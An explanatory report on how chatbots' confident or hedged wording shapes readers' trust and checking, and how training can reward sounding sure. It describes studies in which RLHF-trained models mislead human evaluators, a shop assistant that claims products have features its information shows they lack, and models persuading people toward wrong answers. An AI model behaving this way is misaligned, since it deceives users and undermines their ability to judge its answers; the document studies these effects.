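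People also dislike vague warnings. Kelley and colleagues had respondents mark the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Respondents preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!" to statements that AI makes mistakes, and the researchers advise developers not to keep repeating general warnings. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI products, and the survey measured what people liked rather than what made them check. However, the disclaimer that worked on the law school questions was an instruction to verify.

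### The same reader on unfamiliar questions

Two readers have learned the model's record on the familiar questions of the hundred-answer example. One is used to matched style and gives confident answers a 0.90 probability of being right and hedged ones 0.40. The other is used to uniform hedging and gives every answer 0.70. Both now ask about an unfamiliar subject, where only 48 of 100 answers are right. Neither can tell from the text that accuracy has dropped, so they keep using the same probabilities.

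One way to score these beliefs is by their mean squared error. An answer believed at 0.90 adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a group of answers with belief $q$ and accuracy $a$, the average is

$$a(1-a) + (q-a)^2$$

Lower is better. The results depend on which answers go wrong:

| Questions | Confident answers right | Hedged answers right | Error, one style | Error, matched style |
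|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Unfamiliar, ranking holds | 36 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Unfamiliar, ranking reversed | 24 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 0.298 | 0.406 |

If confident answers are still right more often than hedged ones, matched style keeps a small advantage over uniform hedging, even though the reader's belief in the confident answers is now 30 points too high. If confident answers are right less often than hedged ones, matched style does much worse, because the reader puts the most trust in the answers that are most often wrong.

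Matched style can lose its advantage well before the ranking reverses. Let $g$ be the accuracy of the confident answers minus that of the hedged ones. With these beliefs,

$$\text{error}_{\text{matched}} - \text{error}_{\text{one style}} = 0.06 - 0.24\,g$$

so matching helps only if $g$ is above 0.25. That is half the difference between the two beliefs (0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50). The model's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A general fall in accuracy hurts both readers equally, and only a smaller gap between confident and hedged answers counts against matching.

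Neither reader does well on the unfamiliar questions. Someone who gave every answer a 0.50 chance would have an error of 0.25, lower than any of the four results for those questions.

The result is different for a reader who takes a uniform hedge at face value and gives every answer a 0.40 chance of being right. Their error is 0.300 on familiar questions, twice that of matched style. On unfamiliar questions it is 0.256, which is lower than that of matched style even when the ranking holds. This is because 0.40 is too low for familiar questions but about right for unfamiliar ones. Uniform hedging can therefore protect people who believe the hedge, but it protects them less if they learn from familiar questions to discount it.

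### When an answer is worth checking

Beliefs matter because they affect what readers do. Suppose that checking an answer costs $C$ and always reveals an error, and that accepting a wrong answer does harm $H$. A reader who believes an answer at $q$ should check it when the expected harm exceeds the cost:

$$(1-q)\,H > C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < 1 - \frac{C}{H}$$

The right-hand side is the reader's checking threshold. It is 0.75 if the harm from an error is four times the burden of a check, and 0.60 if the harm is two and a half times the burden.

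| Threshold | Style | Answers checked | Errors accepted, familiar | Errors accepted, ranking holds | Errors accepted, ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | One style | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Matched | 40 | 6 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.60 | One style | 0 | 30 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.60 | Matched | 40 | 6 | 24 | 36 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a belief of 0.70 is too low to accept any answer, so the reader who sees uniform hedging checks every answer and accepts no errors. The reader who sees matched style skips 60 checks. If each check counts as 1 and each accepted error as 4, matching reduces the total loss on familiar questions from 100 to 40 + 24 = 64. On unfamiliar questions, the loss with matching is 136 if the ranking holds and 184 if it reverses, compared with 100 for uniform hedging. Matching had a slightly lower squared error on these questions when the ranking held, but it leads to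 worse decisions at this threshold.

At 0.60, a reader who sees only one style checks nothing, while matched style prompts 40 checks. If each accepted error counts as much as 2.5 checks, matched style reduces the total loss from 75 to 55 on familiar questions and from 130 to 100 on unfamiliar ones where the ranking holds. Where the ranking reverses, the total loss is 130 with either style, because the 40 checks find 16 errors among the hedged answers, and 16 errors count as much as 40 checks.

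Uniform hedging is therefore safer when errors do serious harm and checking takes little effort, provided readers do check everything. When checking takes a lot of effort relative to the harm, uniform hedging leads readers to accept every answer, while matched style at least leads them to check some. The style makes no difference to readers with a threshold above 0.90, who check everything, or below 0.40, who check nothing.

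Few people seem to check everything. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer in Kelley and colleagues' survey, about 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. Their reasons fit the threshold fairly well. Some checked work for clients or anything that might embarrass them, and some didn't bother with unimportant tasks. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". These are self-reports, so people may have overstated how much they check.

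The survey also points to a problem the threshold leaves out. About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That habit won't catch a plausible error on a subject they know little about, and a firm tone might make the error look less suspicious. Others had stopped checking as they came to trust AI. If they learned to trust it on familiar questions, they may be unprepared for errors on unfamiliar ones.

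Readers may not check hedged answers either. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, step-by-step uncertainty scores led people to search the web less and made them less confident in their own final answers. Yet these people reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. If readers respond to hedges this way, the estimate of 40 checks under matched style is too high.

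Under uniform hedging, readers can also easily stop checking. The reader with a belief of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.75 checks everything, but if checking took 20% more effort, the threshold would fall to 0.70 and the reader would check nothing. Tiredness could have that effect. It could also make people reject advice instead of accepting it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. When the AI advised on every decision, people who considered themselves expert accepted less of its advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement.

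### Policies in between

A developer doesn't have to choose between hedging everything equally and following the model's confidence everywhere. One compromise is a ceiling on expressed confidence: answers never sound more than, say, 80% sure, however confident the model is. Another is to warn readers about subjects on which the model is less accurate. For a reader who takes the wording at face value, the squared errors in the example would be:

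| Policy | Familiar | Unfamiliar, ranking holds | Unfamiliar, ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style, believed at 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Matched style | 0.150 | 0.286 | 0.406 |
| Matched style with a ceiling of 0.80 | 0.156 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
| Matched style, with a warning on the unfamiliar subject | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The ceiling does worse by 0.006 on familiar questions and better by 0.030 or 0.054 on unfamiliar ones. But it changes few decisions, because it affects only readers whose threshold for accepting an answer lies between 0.80 and 0.90. For these readers, an error is five to ten times as bad as having to check an answer. A reader with a threshold of 0.75 would still accept every answer believed at 0.80, including the wrong ones. A lower ceiling would affect more readers' decisions but would also make them check more correct answers.

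Readers can also learn to correct for a ceiling. If answers worded at 0.80 are right 90% of the time on familiar questions, readers who notice this will treat them as 90% likely to be right, and the ceiling will no longer protect those readers from the model's overconfidence. A ceiling also hides real differences above it, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.99 would sound no surer than one at 0.85.

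Caution by subject area works better in the example because it applies where the model's confidence is unreliable. The last row of the table is for a developer who recognises the unfamiliar subject, drops the individual hedges there and tells readers that about half the answers are right. Readers then give each answer a 0.48 chance of being right, so it no longer matters whether the ranking holds or reverses. With either of the thresholds above, they would check every answer. A classifier like the one that picked out the specialist medical questions might recognise the subject. Even if it missed a fifth of the unfamiliar questions and the ranking had reversed, the error would be about 0.28, still below the 0.298 for one style.

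Evidence from readers gives this policy some support. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people verify errors and rely on it more appropriately, across three kinds of task. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared topics to see whether people scrutinise answers more when the AI is known to be error-prone on that topic. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of information, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

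The wording of the warning matters too. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the samples it got wrong. Those who read that it was right 80% of the time made errors on 20% of these samples, and those who read neither made errors on 29%. A warning about a subject should probably state how often answers are wrong rather than how often they are right.

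In medicine, developers appear to have moved away from such warnings. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* summarises a study that has not yet been peer reviewed, in which researchers gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the 2025 outputs included a warning that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor didn't count as a warning, so the figure understates how cautious the answers were. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn expects that without the warnings people will worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more.

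A stricter policy would use matched style only on subjects where tests have shown that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and uniform hedging everywhere else. Readers would need to know which style an answer used, or they might mistake uniform hedging for a sign that the model had low confidence in each answer.

The developer also has to decide how much discrimination is enough, and an AUROC just above 0.5 is too low. With the beliefs in the example and 48 of 100 answers right, the break-even gap of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. Other beliefs or a finer scale of hedges would change that figure. Yona and colleagues warn that a single AUROC can obscure a method's practical drawbacks, and they recommend plotting how many correct answers a model must withhold to reach each error rate. An equivalent test for matched style would compare how often the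 firm answers on each subject are wrong with how much readers believe them.

A chatbot could decline to answer on subjects that fail the test, but this might affect how much people trust its other answers. In one condition of an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI withheld its advice on some decisions, and participants knew it advised selectively. The researchers chose those decisions at random, so the remaining advice was no better than in the condition with advice on every decision. Even so, participants who considered themselves expert accepted more of it, while the others tended to accept less. A chatbot that declined to answer on untested subjects might likewise gain some readers' trust on every other subject, whether or not its answers deserved it.

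## Training that rewards being believed

Even when a developer adopts matched style, much of the model's training rewards answers that please readers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people accept an answer more readily when it sounds sure, RLHF can teach the chatbot to sound sure whether or not it is right.

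### Why firm wording pays

Suppose an evaluator who can't judge the answer itself accepts it with a probability $a_s$ that depends only on its style $s$. An accepted right answer earns the model 1 point, an accepted wrong one earns $v$ points, and a rejected answer earns nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$R_s = a_s\,\big[\,p + (1-p)\,v\,\big]$$

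When the reward depends only on acceptance, $v$ is 1 and the reward is $a_s$. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on about 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones. At those rates, dropping the hedge earns an extra 0.80 points per answer, no matter how likely the answer is to be wrong.

Giving no points for accepted wrong answers ($v = 0$) doesn't solve the problem. An answer with a 0.30 chance of being right would earn 0.27 points when stated plainly and 0.03 when hedged. Hedging earns more only if accepted wrong answers lose points. With $v = -3$, for example, the model scores better by hedging below $p = 0.75$, the same threshold as for guessing on a benchmark with that penalty. But applying the penalty requires knowing which answers are wrong.

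When evaluators catch some errors, wrong answers get less reward on average. But firm wording still gets more reward than hedged wording unless evaluators penalize firm mistakes more than hedged ones.

Hedges seem to make people less confident that an answer is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* found that when the AI's wrong moves were hedged, participants' ratings of how likely those moves were to be correct fell by 17 points out of 100. A hedge on a wrong move should have this effect, but a reward based on acceptance would penalize it.

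Reward models penalise hedges too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model that knows the subject should rank four kinds of answer:

$$\text{right, direct} \;\ge\; \text{right, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{wrong, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{wrong, direct}$$

All the reward models in the study scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of what they should do. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it out fell by an average of 22.6%. The study's correction, which uses probes for expressed uncertainty, reduced the bias in every model. These results show that the models reward firm wording, but the study compared ready-made answers, so it doesn't show how much training on such a reward would change a chatbot.

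### When wording has to follow confidence

Under matched style, a model may sound surer only when its measured internal confidence rises. If readers still accept confident answers more often, training rewards higher measured confidence. Learning more facts can raise it, but training can also raise it without adding to the model's knowledge.

Take 100 answers with an internal confidence of 0.60, of which 60 are right. Suppose training pushes confidence up to 0.90 without changing a single answer:

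| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Expressed confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of answers right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A developer who monitored only faithfulness would see nothing wrong, while readers would now believe the 40 wrong answers at 0.90.

Several experiments show that confidence measures can inflate in this way when training rewards them directly. *From the Inside Out* (2026) examines a method that trains a model on questions without known answers by treating the most common answer among its samples as correct. The study used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Agreement between samples quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy stopped improving soon afterwards. The method favoured wrong answers that the model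 gave consistently. A chatbot that based its confidence on agreement between samples would state those answers firmly.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), which presents a way to train AI agents without an external check on their answers, also warns that if many attempts converge on one answer, the reward may reflect a repeated bias in the model rather than evidence.

Training can also inflate confidence measures based on token probabilities. When *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained a model directly on its own certainty, that certainty rose quickly. Accuracy also rose at first, but then the model collapsed. Training was stable and performance was better when the study used certainty only to weight a model's attempts relative to one another. So rewarding confidence doesn't always ruin the measure, and much depends on how the developer applies the reward.

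None of these experiments involved readers. When the reward depends on readers accepting an answer, the model's confidence affects the reward only through the answer's wording, so the pressure on the confidence measure may be weaker. A developer could also compute confidence from a frozen copy of the model, which training can't alter. The chatbot might still learn to give answers that the frozen copy is wrongly confident about, but it could no longer raise its score just by becoming surer of everything.

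### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

The best-known early demonstration that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

For the story questions, the team tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of earlier arguments, and a general one on users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the team based the reward on whether each one passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

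People then judged the outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers to the story questions had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Approval (change in points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
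| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, if at all, but people approved of them more. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

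Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, given for choosing the right option or passing every test. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the story questions, the reward did not improve the arguments, which were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

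This contrast suggests that the damage comes from the difference between being right and seeming right. It is weaker evidence about tone. In the paper's examples, arguments from before and after training open with the same words, such as "I think Answer B is right", but the support that follows is different. The trained model invented more plausible statistics, picked out passages that seemed to fit, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through. Its programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Detail is part of expressed confidence, so some of these changes are stylistic in a broad sense, but the training also changed the evidence and the code.

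### A dispute about the experiment

The story experiment also had a more basic problem. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for the chatbot to work out the answer. The reward models were given no story, so they had no basis for recognising a right answer. When the original set-up was re-run, the trained model picked the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

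The ICLR Blogposts team then repeated training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer Llama model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original. The team concludes that the missing text entirely explains why the reward had risen without any gain in accuracy, but its own results don't quite support this. When it kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or the written-out reasoning must have mattered too.

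The original researchers reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that many companies without the largest budgets also truncate text in training, and that withholding the story imitates reviewers who have no time to read long documents. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

Nobody repeated the tests with human evaluators on the corrected model, so it might be right 72% of the time and still argue more persuasively for its remaining errors, which is the outcome that matters most for readers. But the corrected run does limit how far one can generalise from the original. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper without an experiment, argues that RLHF produces confident fabrication because the reward doesn't depend on truth. That is too strong if the reward model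 can check the answer against a source, since being right is then one way to earn approval. The argument fits better where evaluators can't check, as often happens when people ask a chatbot about something they don't know.

### Pleasing the customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested models trained for immediate user satisfaction in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. The assistant's information says that the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or leaves the matter open, and there were 1,200 scenarios of each kind. A second language model classified what the assistant told the customer. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

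| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before → after | Said it was unknown, before → after | Said it lacked the feature, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not stated | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle column is the closest these results come to measuring hedging. When the assistant didn't know, it admitted this 62.3% of the time before training and only 9.7% afterwards. Positive claims also became much less informative. The three situations were equally common, so about 73% of positive claims were backed by the assistant's information before training and only 39% afterwards.

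Liang and colleagues measured the model's internal belief from its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions about the same features. The model's claims came to depend much less on this belief. The researchers conclude that the model had mostly not become confused about the facts but had stopped reporting them. A faithfulness check should catch much of this behaviour, because the claims no longer matched the internal probabilities. Making answers sound only as sure as the model is would block this way of gaining approval, so the confidence measure would become the next thing for training to exploit.

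This experiment, too, tests more than style. "It has 5G" and "I don't know whether it has 5G" are different claims, and the assistant told customers that products had features its own information showed they lacked. Unsupported claims, true but misleading statements, and vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest" also became more common after training. Rewarding satisfaction can therefore remove an honest "I don't know" while adding wording that sounds cautious and commits to nothing. A developer who only counted cautious phrases might think the model had become more careful.

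### Rewards from real users

Ratings from ordinary users are an even more direct measure of whether people liked an answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots already in public use, tested models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The team found these models unsuitable as a direct training target, even though their scores agreed closely with those of its usual reward model.

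Users often saved their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that came after a clarifying question, so the predictor learned to favour long answers over clarifying questions, which are one way to express doubt. For an incomplete question, like those in *Wrong with Confidence*, asking for the missing detail is often the best reply, but this reward would discourage it. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor rewarded flattery. The team kept the predictors only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

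Neither finding measures whether a chatbot sounds surer after training on user feedback. A more artificial experiment put confident wording into the reward itself. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a list $T$ of 11 expressions, including "definitely", "no doubt" and "of course", and added this bonus to the reward:

$$r_{\text{conf}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of expressions from } T \text{ in the answer}}{11},\; 0.5\right)$$

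Each expression is worth about 0.09 points, and six bring an answer to the maximum. The bonus stands in for human raters who prefer confident answers. The same training also rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so the results can't isolate the effect of the confident words. The researchers also wrote the preference for confidence into the reward, so the results can't show whether real feedback would create such a preference.

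Most of the wrong chatbot answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were plain statements, neither hedged nor openly assertive. This is more consistent with a training reward that penalises hedges than with one that favours words like "definitely", although the data can't show the cause.

### Training against a listener

Training can also use a reader's reaction to make style more honest. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had one model answer trivia questions while another played a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. They told the listener to ignore what it knew and removed the answer itself from the text, so it had to judge mainly by how sure the rest sounded. The training then ranked the outcomes as follows:

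$$\text{right, accepted} \;=\; \text{wrong, rejected} \;>\; \text{right, rejected} \;>\; \text{wrong, accepted}$$

The worst outcome is a wrong answer that the listener accepts, which corresponds to a negative $v$ in the earlier formula. A wrong answer that the listener rejects scores the same as a right one that it accepts, so the model benefits from sounding doubtful when it is wrong.

The team sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 questions, formed pairs according to this ranking, and trained Mistral and Llama models on them with direct preference optimization. For the base Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's judgements on new questions rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58, so most of the gain came from including the listener's reaction.

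The effect carried over to people in a small test. Five annotators judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after training, and the team excluded questions the annotators already knew the answer to. The annotators accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 after. Their acceptance of right answers hardly changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37.

Some of that improvement may come from the model answering fewer questions. In the automatic test, it gave no usable answer to 25% of the questions after training, compared with 0.8% before. People can easily reject "I don't know", so the figures may overstate how much the wording improved in the answers it did give.

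This method teaches the model to sound sure when its answer is right. It doesn't aim for faithfulness and never computes internal confidence. In training, a confident error that the listener accepts counts as a failure, whereas under matched style, its firm tone would count as correct. But the developer needs questions with known answers. The model can also learn only from differences it can detect between right and wrong answers, so an error it can't distinguish from a right answer will still sound firm.

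The trained model used more detail and a more authoritative tone when it was sure, so its confident wrong answers may sound even firmer than before. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor happened, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave as its reason, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that users may find this rude. The larger risk is that the same tone made the 17 wrong answers that people still accepted more convincing, but the team doesn't report how sure people were of them.

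*ConfTuner* (2025) criticises the method for relying on a model's inaccurate judgement of which responses sound confident. If the listener misreads a phrase, the speaker learns to use it wrongly. Other work, such as *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), drops the listener and rewards accurate reports of confidence.

### Isolating the effect on style

There is good evidence of an incentive to sound sure. People accept hedged answers less often, and reward models score them lower even when the answer is wrong and the hedge is deserved. There is also evidence that training on approval can make errors more convincing, but the story experiment is disputed, and the shop assistant changed its claims as well as its wording. None of these studies trained a chatbot for acceptance while keeping the content of its answers fixed, so we don't know how much such training affects style alone.

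The listener method already has most of the parts for such an experiment. With ten responses per question, many will give the same answer in different words. A researcher could pair only those, so that the two responses differ in wording but not in the answer, and train three copies of a model:

- One learns to prefer whichever response the listener accepted.
- One learns to prefer the accepted response when the answer is right and the rejected one when it is wrong.
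- One learns from randomly chosen preferences, to show what the training does by itself.

People who don't know the answers would then judge all three copies on new questions. If rewarding acceptance changes style, the first copy should sound surer than the third on both right and wrong answers, but be no more accurate.

To test whether the pressure moves to the confidence measure, a researcher would train another copy of the model for acceptance but penalise it whenever its wording departs from its internal confidence. The researcher would compute that confidence from both the copy and a frozen version of the original model, using token probabilities, P(True) and repeated samples. If the copy's wording still matches its internal confidence, and it grows more confident than the frozen version in the same answers while its accuracy stays the same, then training has inflated the measure and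 the wording has passed that inflation on to readers.

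## When confident style becomes manipulation

Training can make a chatbot sound too sure without anyone intending it. A company can also do this on purpose, and it has more reason to when the chatbot's style matches the model's confidence. Readers who have learned to ignore a style that never varies won't be swayed by firmer wording. With matched style, rewording a hedged answer to sound confident would raise readers' belief in it from 0.40 to 0.90 in the hundred-answer example.

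### When cheap words are credible

A chatbot can open an answer with "I'm certain" as easily as with "I'm not sure". Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort to send and that the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender of such messages knows more than the receiver, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

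Suppose an answer's chance of being right, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants to believe the answer at $\theta$, but the company wants the reader to believe it at $\theta + b$, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. The company uses hedged wording below some boundary $x$ and firm wording above it. A reader who knows this believes hedged answers at $x/2$ and firm ones at $(1+x)/2$. The rule is stable only if the company has no preference between the two wordings at the boundary:

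$$(x+b) - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1+x}{2} - (x+b), \quad\text{that is,}\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of $b = 0.10$, answers sound firm from 0.30 upwards, and an informed reader gives them a confidence of only 0.65. Readers could not trust a finer scale of hedges. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, even a choice between two wordings conveys nothing. If $b$ is 0, the company gains nothing by exaggerating, so the wording can reveal $\theta$ exactly. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state more generally that full revelation is possible when interests coincide, and that messages are worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss.

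A signal can stay informative despite a conflict of interest if faking it costs more than sending it honestly. The classic example is Spence's 1973 model of education, which Koessler (2008) simplifies in lecture slides also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*. Workers have an ability of 1 or 3, and employers pay what they think a worker's ability is. A course that teaches nothing useful costs the able worker 1 and the less able worker 3. If employers pay 3 to those who took it and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gets 3 − 1 = 2 by taking it, which is more than the 1 from skipping it. The less able worker would get 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than 1, so only the able worker takes the course and employers can infer ability from it.

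Firm wording is as easy to attach to a wrong answer as to a right one, so any deterrent has to come from a penalty for misuse. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies communication with such penalties, a middle ground between cheap talk and disclosures that the receiver can verify. The obvious penalty is a damaged reputation, but *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who wants to seem well informed typically has a reason not to report truthfully, even when the receiver later finds out what was true.

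### Human advisers and scattered errors

People do punish advisers who were confident and wrong. According to *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), witnesses lose more credibility for errors they were confident about. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment from this work with two witnesses to a car accident. People believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they believed the unsure one more. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is justified until they get evidence about a source's calibration, and then judge by that evidence.

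This protection depends on people finding out about the errors. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from an adviser who was about 95% or about 30% confident. On the first five photographs, the adviser was always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. In a second experiment, feedback was missing or cost something, and confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's performance record.

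Chatbot users are mostly in the position of that second group. Suppose a user reads the 60 confident answers from the hundred-answer example, six of which are wrong, and checks one answer in 20 at random. The chance of missing all six errors is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Among a million such users, roughly three quarters would never catch a confident error. The rest would catch about 300,000 in total, but these would hurt the company only if somebody collected them.

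Overconfident people can also avoid blame when their confidence is hard to tie to a specific false claim. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it nonverbally. After learning that the overconfident people had performed poorly, participants rated those who had used words below cautious people, but still rated those who had shown confidence nonverbally above cautious people. Nonverbal confidence lost this advantage when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. A chatbot's written answer has no posture or voice, but its detail and authoritative tone may give a company the same excuse, that the answer never said it was certain.

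### Four cases

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as deceptive only if there is clear evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false belief. A false statement alone isn't enough, and true statements can qualify if the speaker selects or frames them to mislead.

The style of an answer can mislead readers about how likely it is to be right. Style is manipulative when someone sets the wording to make readers more or less confident in an answer than that person thinks is justified, while relying on them to take the wording as an honest report. This definition doesn't cover a developer who limits how confident a model can sound because it is known to be overconfident. The limited answers express less confidence than the model has internally, but they bring readers closer to what the developer believes.

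Consider a shop's chatbot that normally sounds firm when its internal confidence is above 0.90. Customers ask it which chargers fit their phones.

| Case | Internal confidence | Wording | Judgement | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It says a charger fits, and is wrong | 0.95 | Firm | Mistaken | The developer, for the quality of the confidence measure |
| It says a charger fits, but internally doubts it | 0.40 | Firm | Misleading, and dishonest if somebody intended it | Whoever trained or instructed it to sound firm |
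| It hedges a true answer that a rival's charger fits | 0.95 | Hedged | Dishonest | Whoever wanted to steer the customer away |
| It recommends the shop's own charger under a looser rule | 0.65 | Firm | Dishonest unless the shop says so | The shop |

Nobody tried to mislead the customer in the case of the faithful error. But if tests show that the model's confidence on some subject doesn't indicate whether its answers are right, as they did in specialist medicine, firm wording there would overstate the developer's own best estimate. Keeping that wording because it sells would be manipulation, even though every answer still matched the model's internal confidence.

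If a chatbot has low confidence that a charger will fit but tells a customer it surely will, it has misrepresented the odds, even if the charger fits. Many current chatbots sound sure of answers in which they have low internal confidence. This is a defect if it is a by-product of training that nobody noticed. The developer has less of an excuse after measuring the problem, and none if it still advertises that the chatbot's tone matches its confidence.

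The hedged answer about the rival's charger may contain no false statements. "Compatibility can vary" is true of chargers in general. But it misleads here because the model is almost sure about this charger, and the customer will take the hedge as a sign that the model is unsure.

The looser rule for the shop's own products is the hardest to detect, because firmer wording still goes with higher confidence. Suppose the model is calibrated and its confidence in these recommendations is spread evenly between 0.60 and 1. With the usual threshold of 0.90, 95% of its firm recommendations would be right. If the shop lowered the threshold to 0.60, only 80% would be. The customer has learned what firm wording means from other questions and has no reason to think it means less here.

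A lower threshold for firm answers is honest as long as those answers are right about equally often wherever the chatbot uses them. The best threshold can differ between models and sets of questions, as it did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The developer shares the blame if it lets shops change the threshold without telling customers.

### Persuasion toward wrong answers

None of the main persuasion experiments tested these cases directly, but they show how well language models can mislead when told to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human who earned money for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the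 researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed humans | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than the paid humans did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also beat humans at promoting wrong answers, though the human results came from the earlier experiment.

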